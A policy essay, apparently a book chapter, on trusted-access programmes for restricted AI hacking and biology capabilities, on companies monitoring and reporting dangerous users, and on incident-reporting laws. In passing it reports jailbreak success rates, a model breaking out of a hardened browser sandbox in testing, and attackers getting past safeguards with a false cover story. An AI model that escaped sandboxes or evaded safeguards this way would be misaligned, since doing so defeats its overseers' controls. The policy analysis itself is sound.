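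## Who should be allowed to use the most dangerous capabilities?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can offer a capability to some customers and withhold it from the rest. During 2026 the leading American developers did this with hacking and, on a smaller scale, with biology. This practice is usually called trusted access. The company can tell little about a user's intent from a single request, so it vets users before giving them the sensitive capabilities.

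### How controlled access works

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that differ in detail but follow much the same steps.

1. The developer classifies the capability. OpenAI has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at that level, the company's first model there, after tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
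2. The developer makes refusal the default. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that detect such requests and block them. Accounts that look risky get stricter limits.
3. Applicants prove who they are and why they need more. An individual may have to show a passport and take a live selfie, while a company supplies its registration number and evidence of its security work.
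4. The developer grants a tier. Each higher tier unlocks more dangerous work for fewer people.
5. The developer keeps records of use. Anthropic by default stores the data of customers using its Mythos models for 30 days.
6. The developer narrows or withdraws access if it finds abuse.

Models that refuse dangerous requests by default can still be tricked into complying. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would get past the model would be nearly 60 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers and account bans stop some of what the model lets through. Still, Anthropic's *Statement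 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

Identity checks are harder to get past with a false story. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign only had to tell Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms. It would now have to prove that claim to get the restricted capabilities. An intelligence service could probably pass the check by using a front company or a recruit inside a real firm, but a lone extortionist would find it much harder.

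### From structured access to customer checks

Toby Shevlane set out the general idea, which he called structured access, in a 2022 paper. Developers had tended either to publish a model's weights or to keep the model to themselves. He argued for letting people use a model through an online service without being able to copy it or alter it freely. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 in roughly this way since 2020. Meta took a looser approach with its Llama model in 2023, sending the weights to researchers who asked for them. Bernardi and colleagues note that the model leaked online within a week.

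Online services let developers keep control of their models, but most services asked customers for little more than an email address and a payment card. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed an idea from banking and proposed stricter customer checks by cloud companies, which rent out the chips that train large models. American export controls stopped some foreign firms from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting time on them. Under the proposal, a cloud company would verify any customer who rented more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered only frontier developers. A cloud company can also suspend a customer at any time, while a chip maker has no such control after a sale.

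Egan and Heim focused mainly on people who train models. Running a finished model takes far less computing, so a threshold set for training would miss a criminal who rents a few machines to run an open-weight model. The 2026 programmes check the people who use a model, but each covers only its own company's models.

### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a small pilot. In April it was expanding the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. OpenAI then introduced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking that a repair holds. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks that security staff carry out on their own organisation's systems to find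 weaknesses before a real attacker does.

When OpenAI announced the Astra release in September, it limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that these included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but by the end of November it had followed only in part. Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organisation that also held Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. An independent researcher approved for Blue therefore got the same Astra as the general public, though they got fewer refusals from some of OpenAI's less capable models.

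Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two versions of the company's strongest model. Fable is public, while Mythos is restricted and has some of the safeguards lifted. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain high-risk topics, the service passes the question to a weaker model. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that maintain critical software and infrastructure. It had set up the group in April around the earlier Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to any security team or individual who could pass the checks in its Cyber Verification Program. Life scientists apply through a separate scheme, and approval for hacking work does not lift the biology safeguards.

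| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue, for organisations and adults applying alone | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals |
| Authorised attacks | Red, for organisations only | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Highest level | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval within Red | Specialized Access, up to 25 users, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
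| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic, working with the US government on Specialized Access |
| Target for a decision | None published | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| After a refusal | No appeal in the programme's rules | Applicants may reapply after seven days; no appeal in the programme's rules |

Higher tiers require much more evidence from applicants. For Defense Access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires proof of identity, a description of the applicant's security work and a promise to follow basic precautions. These requirements check an applicant's identity much better than their intentions. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the public catalogue. A small firm without these can show a year-old registration, two certified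 testers and a recent client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Some activities are forbidden at every tier, including extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data.

OpenAI publishes less about how it chooses applicants. The criteria it lists are identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, and it says that buying its services does not guarantee approval. It also required individual members to use hardware security keys from September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Without this requirement, a thief who stole an approved user's password would gain that user's access without being vetted.

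#### Government control and appeals

Both companies choose their own customers, but the US government has overruled them. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but said the technique exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an interest in playing the problem down. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the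 controls. OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Applicants have little recourse when a company refuses them. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, verification "does not support retries or appeals". In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing approved access when a paid plan lapsed, then learning after renewing it that support staff could not override the failed check. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic lets people try again with better evidence, and its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions that staff can look at identity records to review an appeal. But the rules of its cyber programme provide no way to appeal a decision to anyone independent, and they allow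 Anthropic to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic wrote in June that when the government blocks a model, it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Applicants to Anthropic's own programme could reasonably ask for a similar process. A law could require companies to give written reasons for their decisions and use an outside reviewer, without requiring them to admit any particular applicant.

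#### Published results

The largest published result comes from Project Glasswing. By early June its members had identified more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in their own code, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI reports that its own researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. This shows what the tool can do, but not how outside customers use it.

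Anthropic has also published limited evidence on how much the safeguards hinder ordinary users. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model scored 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and the public version scored 74.6 percent. At least on that test, blocking dangerous requests barely affected legitimate research. Safeguards interfere more with security work. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

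Neither company's programme rules include the number of applicants refused or approved users expelled. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting catches criminals, mostly inconveniences honest researchers, or does both. The count of flaws also covers only those found, though the number repaired would be a better measure of security.

### How much time does restriction buy?

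Restricting a closed model works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months overall. In July AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates come from tests, and an open-weight model tuned to do well on tests may be further behind in practice. Restriction can fail sooner if someone steals the closed model's weights.

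According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company's Project Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models reached the public or malicious actors. To use that time, defenders have to scan their software, identify which reported flaws are real and serious, write and test repairs, and install them on every affected machine.

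AI speeds up finding software flaws more than fixing them. Repairs still need people, and Anthropic's scanning service requires a human to approve each one. Many widely used open-source programs depend on volunteers, who may suddenly receive hundreds of valid reports. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is worse off than before. This danger is growing as AI gets better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of this skill. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, but Astra also far outperformed its predecessor on 20 more recent flaws.

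Whether a few months is enough therefore depends on the system. Browsers update themselves within days. A power plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to install new software, and a hospital may own a scanner that will never get an update because its maker has gone out of business. Software updates can't protect people from biological threats, so a four-month delay helps there only if governments use it for slower work such as better DNA screening.

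Defenders also got access at different times. Glasswing members got Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's larger business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code from late August, and most security teams could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until October. If AISI's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models of similar ability would have appeared between August and November. Most of the head start would then have gone to the few hundred organisations Anthropic had picked, although everyone who uses their software benefits from the repairs.

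Anthropic's August announcement describes a way to widen access sooner by giving people the model's results but not direct use of the model. A customer of a security product might receive a list of suggested repairs but be unable to request an attack. This is much safer than direct access because a user who cannot send instructions cannot easily persuade the model to do something it would otherwise refuse. It suits routine scanning better than research, where investigators need to follow up unexpected results with new questions.

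### Objections to trusted access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that a security firm's success now depends partly on which models it may use, and that AI companies help decide this. Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest because they sell security tools themselves and also decide which security firms may build products on their restricted models. Anthropic approves each such product separately and does not yet approve any that let customers instruct the model directly.

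Defenders of the programmes can reply that somebody has to choose, and that the developer knows the model best and loses money on every honest customer it turns away. In October, Anthropic also published the grounds on which it might refuse an organisation, including work outside defence, an identity it cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which a government could compel the organisation to share its access. It takes more care over organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible, and publishing them helps, but they are broad enough to justify almost any refusal. The objection is therefore a better argument for outside review than for giving everyone access.

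Small organisations and poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that they are left out. Project Glasswing's June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for water companies, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff, but it starts with the United States. Anthropic's $15 million programme for smaller American governments covers only its public models, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Subsidies also don't solve the whole problem, because from 15 December even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and an end to long-lived access keys, and a rural hospital may have nobody who can set that up.

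The companies' best answer is that much of the benefit reaches people who don't have access themselves. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, users in Nairobi get the fix as well as users in New York. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which poorer countries use as heavily as rich ones. But these fixes don't protect a tax system that a ministry commissioned from a local contractor. Nobody outside the country is likely to scan that system, so the ministry or a firm working for it would need its own access.

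Identity checks also reduce privacy. An outside company, Persona, holds applicants' identity documents and selfies for Anthropic, under a contract that limits what it may do with them. Anthropic also keeps what users of its restricted models type. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring could now make users' activity visible to the government. Anthropic's later promise to report malicious activity to the US government supports this warning. A researcher in Europe who investigates American spyware, for example, might well choose a weaker model to avoid leaving a permanent record.

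One mitigation is to ask people for less information. Those who review code or install known fixes can use the public models without applying to the cyber programme. Anthropic also plans to let organisations keep the stored data in cloud systems they control, with automated monitoring. That would help companies more than individuals, who still have to submit their documents.

### The case for open release

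Supporters of open-weight models think that trusted access gives a few companies too much control over a technology that everyone will need. They argue that when anyone can download a model, universities and small firms can build on it without permission, markets stay competitive, and independent researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on its maker's account. Bernardi and colleagues favour some restrictions but accept that all these benefits are real. Some developers go further and release models without safeguards. The French company Mistral said it did so to "empower users to test and refine moderation".

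Supporters of open release also cite security. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a 2024 essay that if all models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would not. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data abroad, and a foreign government can't switch the model off. When Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. Supporters of open release had been warning about that sort of dependence for years.

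They also think critics should judge an open-weight model by its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. Publishing one more model that writes convincing phishing messages adds almost nothing if ten others are free to download.

That last argument holds for most models, but not for the first to reach a dangerous new level. Releasing such a model openly gives defenders no head start over attackers, and the developer cannot take it back if it turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. Open release of less capable models has already done harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite sexual images of real people made without their consent, and AI-generated images of child abuse.

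The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a restriction lasting only a few months is compatible with open release later. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that limits based on how a model compares with others at the time may stay workable for longer than limits based on a fixed level of ability. A developer could give defenders immediate access to a model that leads the field in hacking, but withhold its weights from the public until the most exposed organisations have had time to patch their systems. Older and weaker models could stay open. This seems the most defensible policy for hacking, provided that defenders outside the big companies also get early access. The delay would have to be longer for biology, perhaps much longer, because defences take years to build. The policy would also depend on the developers who publish the leading open-weight models, some of whom are Chinese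 companies that American and European rules only partly cover.

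## Who should watch for misuse, and whom must they tell?

Trusted access checks only the users who ask for restricted capabilities. An AI company learns what other users want mainly from what they type. The company is therefore usually the first to know when someone misuses a model on its own servers, and often the only one. The law still leaves it largely free to decide whom to tell.

### How a company finds misuse

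Detection usually starts with classifiers that score conversations for signs of fraud, malicious software or planned violence. Staff read the highest-scoring conversations, look at the rest of the account and decide whether to ban the user or take further action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes an extra stage for cases that may lead to serious harm, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

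In one case these steps worked. A 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that cites the German newspaper Bild.

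The police were the right people to tell because the threat was to one person they could find and protect. They can do much less about a hacker in another country. In a hacking case, the victims need to know first, as when Anthropic warned the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign. A government agency such as AISI can check whether other companies' models have the same weakness. Those companies need to know which methods and accounts to look for, since a banned user can sign up with a competitor the same day. A public threat report reaches defenders nobody thought to contact, but attackers also read it and learn which of their methods the company has noticed.

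### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious harm. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Those rates would be very good for software that has to infer users' intentions. Human reviewers then keep 90 percent of the true alerts and remove 99 percent of the false ones.

| | Planning serious harm | Not planning it | Share of alerts that are right |
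|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| After the monitor | 900 | about 100,000 | under 1% |
| After human review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

The monitor performs poorly because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more alerts than the dangerous users do. Review filters out most of the false alerts, but it also misses 90 dangerous cases in addition to the 100 the monitor misses.

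If the law made companies report every alert, they would therefore send the police about 101,000 names, more than 99 percent of them wrong. Requiring reports only after review would reduce that to about 1,800 names, nearly half of them right. Any duty to report should begin when a trained person has read the conversation and reached a conclusion.

The review is feasible. At 15 minutes an alert, it would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for some 15 people. Accuracy is harder to achieve. If the reviewers removed only 90 percent of the false alerts, 10,000 would remain, and the share of alerts that were right would fall to 7.5 percent. It would fall to the same level with good reviewers if only 100 users were planning harm. A badly designed penalty could also ruin the review by pushing companies to report anything doubtful, as banks do with suspicious-activity reports.

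These figures are invented, and no AI company seems to have published real error rates for this kind of monitoring. Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table implies. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. Even someone who had read every word of his chats couldn't be sure whether he was one of the 1,000 or one of the 99,999,000.

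### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described gun violence over several days. Some employees thought she might commit real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Mint. OpenAI banned the account, and she opened another. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company wrote that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police.

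On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and wounded 25 others in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). No rule had required it to report her sooner. Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* explains that Canadian privacy law leaves the decision to the company, which "may" disclose personal information if it believes there is a risk of significant harm.

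#### What OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives on 24 February and complained afterwards that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Within days, OpenAI promised to notify police of credible threats even if the user had named no target or time, as Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reported. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, in a letter reproduced in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI said that under its new protocol it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to police, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

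According to Mint, OpenAI had typically made about 15 to 30 referrals to law enforcement a year. On 30 October it announced that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate at least 26 times as high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that it gave no breakdown either, so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals involved real threats. The number is still small for a service that had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. It is about one referral a year per million users, compared with 18 per million in the example above.

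OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give fewer details about past mass attacks and would be more cautious with users whose recent chats show warning signs. A first Community Safety Report should appear in early 2027 and cover the second half of 2026, with another every six months, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. The reports would be much more useful if they included what the police found, because a company can't correct its threshold for referrals without learning which ones were right.

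#### What governments did

Canada's federal government chose disclosure over a duty to report. Its Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would require AI chatbot companies to publish their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of notifications they make, according to Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026). A later statutory review would consider whether to make notification compulsory. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater.

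None of this is law yet. *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (CityNews, 2026) reported in November that the bill still had to pass committee and then both houses of Parliament, and *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes hearings still under way at the start of December. For now, Canadians rely on OpenAI's promises, which bind no other company.

British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In September the province also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company's own review team had recommended a referral to the RCMP and that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

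It is very uncertain whether a call would have been enough. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and officers would have needed lawful grounds to do more than visit. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was. But a call would have let the police compare the chats with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do. The ban didn't make that possible, and it didn't keep her off ChatGPT.

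### Older duties to report people

American law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. Reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes them on to the police. Companies don't have to look for the material, partly because a search compelled by the government could count as a government search and need a warrant. Many large companies search anyway, mostly by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images.

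This duty is easier to apply than a duty to report dangerous chatbot users would be, because the image is itself illegal and a match with a known image is rarely wrong. Yet Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) that police struggled to pick out the urgent reports, often because companies had left out basic information. The centre received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Software makes more errors when it judges images that don't match a known one. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had flagged a father who photographed his son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

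Therapists are a closer comparison, because they also have to predict violence from conversation. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A later statute limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

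That statute would not have covered the Canadian case unless the shooter had identified her victims, and nothing in OpenAI's account of its review suggests she did. An AI company also knows less than a therapist, because it has a transcript but has never met the user and may not know whether the user is writing a novel.

Some evidence suggests that the duty to warn backfired. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states as they adopted different versions of the duty and estimated that a mandatory one raised homicides by about 5 percent. He attributes this to patients no longer confiding in therapists, or to therapists avoiding dangerous patients. The estimate seems too large, since people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, and other differences between the states may account for part of it. But it is still a good reason not to assume that a duty to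 report will save lives.

A sensible reporting duty for AI companies would borrow from both models. It would apply once trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible risk of death or serious injury to others, but it would not require companies to search for such users. It would protect a company that reports, or decides not to, in good faith after a proper review. If British Columbia's allegation is true, such a duty would have barred executives from overruling reviewers who had reached that conclusion in the Tumbler Ridge case. Canada's decision to start with disclosure is also defensible, but only if the companies publish error rates and the government acts on them.

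### Reports about a developer's own failures

While the duties above concern dangerous users, other laws require developers to report serious failures of their own models or security, such as the theft of a model's weights. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how they can comply.

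| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises that risk | A closely similar list | Death, serious harm to health, rights or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach |
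| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after learning of the incident or having good reason to believe it occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who reads it | The Office of Emergency Services; urgent warnings go to the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

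In New York, the financial regulator's office reads the reports. The attorney general, whose office has a new AI unit, can sue developers that fail to file them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million. These penalties are trivial for companies with billions in revenue, so the laws depend mostly on companies wanting to avoid a public lawsuit.

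The American triggers for reporting misuse are very narrow. California defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or wounded 33 people and was not one of those kinds of incident. The 2025 espionage campaign probably would not have qualified either, because human operators directed it and nobody has reported damage on that scale. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, California's law would not require a report until somebody was hurt. The European code requires a report of such a breach within five days, which is much more sensible because the authorities can then act before anyone uses the stolen model.

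California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but a hospital that relies on an affected model may hear of a problem a year late, and only in general terms. The office can pass reports to other agencies but doesn't have to warn other developers. Outside auditors and whistleblowers may find some of what companies fail to report.

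### Learning from near misses

These laws mostly apply only after serious harm, whereas people in aviation have learned a great deal from events in which nobody was hurt. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

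The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and send out alerts. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

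The system has received more than two million reports, and Britain and several other countries have built similar ones. Its effect on safety is hard to prove. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but engines, simulators and collision-warning systems also improved, and no study seems to have isolated the contribution of the reports. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs. The best evidence for the system is that people told NASA things they had been reluctant to tell the regulator, and that the reports exposed specific hazards, such as misleading charts, which the authorities could then fix.

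An AI version could collect cases such as a jailbreak that a company's own testers discovered, or a classifier that stopped working for a week unnoticed. A neutral body would have to run it and could not share individual reports with the enforcers. Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a rival could often guess which developer had filed a report. The body would also have to be careful about what it published, because hackers would read it too. It could send full details to other developers at once, then publish only the general lesson after they have fixed the problem.

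### Sharing reports between companies and countries

The United warning stayed inside one airline, and AI companies could easily repeat that mistake. In 2025, though, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is voluntary and private, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or how quickly. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security, modelled on those that banks and power companies have used for years.

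Sharing incident reports across borders is less developed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for describing AI incidents in 2025. If regulators adopted it, a developer could file the same report in California, New York and Brussels, and analysts could compare the results. Governments would also need to warn one another quickly, because an attack in one country may reach another within hours. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments quickly agreed on a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross a border. A similar arrangement for AI could begin with a list of officials in each country who can be reached at any hour.

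Governments should treat reports about methods differently from reports about people. Sharing a description of a new attack technique with many countries poses little risk to anyone's rights. But a general duty to report dangerous users to their own police would put protest organisers at serious risk in countries where the police consider them dangerous. OpenAI's arrangement with Canada is easier to defend, because it covers threats of violence and the reports go to a police force that answers to independent courts.

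### Privacy, chilled speech and unmonitored models

The privacy objection is that a duty to report would turn private conversations into a source of police intelligence. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes this case in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argues that the same standard would presumably apply to nearly everything people write, since emails and stored documents also pass through technology companies. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he says he sees little difference between monitoring chatbots and having Google monitor email.

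Even Canada's milder bill worries some critics. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, warns in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies facing large penalties and vague duties will send the police false positives to be safe. The police would then see private messages that they would otherwise need a court's permission to read. The bill states that companies need not search proactively for harmful content, according to Western Standard's *Liberals table bill banning social media accounts for children under 16*. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who threatens violence unless some system checks what the user types, so Neilson is right that the bill assumes monitoring.

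The leading companies already monitor users, however, and would do so without a law. Without one, they set their own threshold for reporting someone and don't have to tell anyone how often they are wrong. A good law could reduce the intrusion by letting a company pass on only the threatening messages and the user's identity without a court order. It could also require the company to delete false alerts quickly and to tell people afterwards that it had reported them, unless this would endanger someone. Wrongful reports would still do harm. OpenAI has noted that a young person and their family can be distressed when police arrive unannounced.

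Monitoring can also discourage people from asking lawful questions. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about American mass surveillance, and that the effect lasted. Most of those readers were presumably students and other curious people. If chatbots are monitored, a person with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a system that could have suggested help. Publishing the threshold for reporting would reassure novelists and historians that their questions won't be reported to the police, but too precise a threshold would also help would-be attackers work out what to leave out. Companies could publish examples of what they do and don't report without revealing exactly how their classifiers work.

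Misusers can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Some will, and they will give up less by switching as those models improve. But the espionage group of 2025 used a monitored model, though it could probably have run its own, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her. These cases suggest that convenience and quality keep some dangerous users on services where a company can notice them. They don't show how many others have already left, because nobody monitors privately run models. Monitoring will probably remain most useful against impulsive people acting alone, and lose its value soonest against intelligence services and organised criminals.

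## Who checks that AI companies keep their safety commitments?

The companies that vet users and monitor conversations also judge how well they do both, and they have reasons to be lenient with themselves. Blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers, and reviewers cost money without bringing any in. Outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish to learn whether its identity checks stop criminals or how many dangerous users its reviewers miss.

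An outside auditor could test directly whether a company keeps its safety commitments. It could apply for restricted access in the name of a fake security firm, much as the MIT researchers placed disguised orders for DNA. It could try several thousand jailbreaks on the public model, read a random sample of the conversations that reviewers had cleared, and look for banned users who had returned under new names. It could then compare the results with the company's safety framework, which lists the safeguards the company promises at each level of danger.

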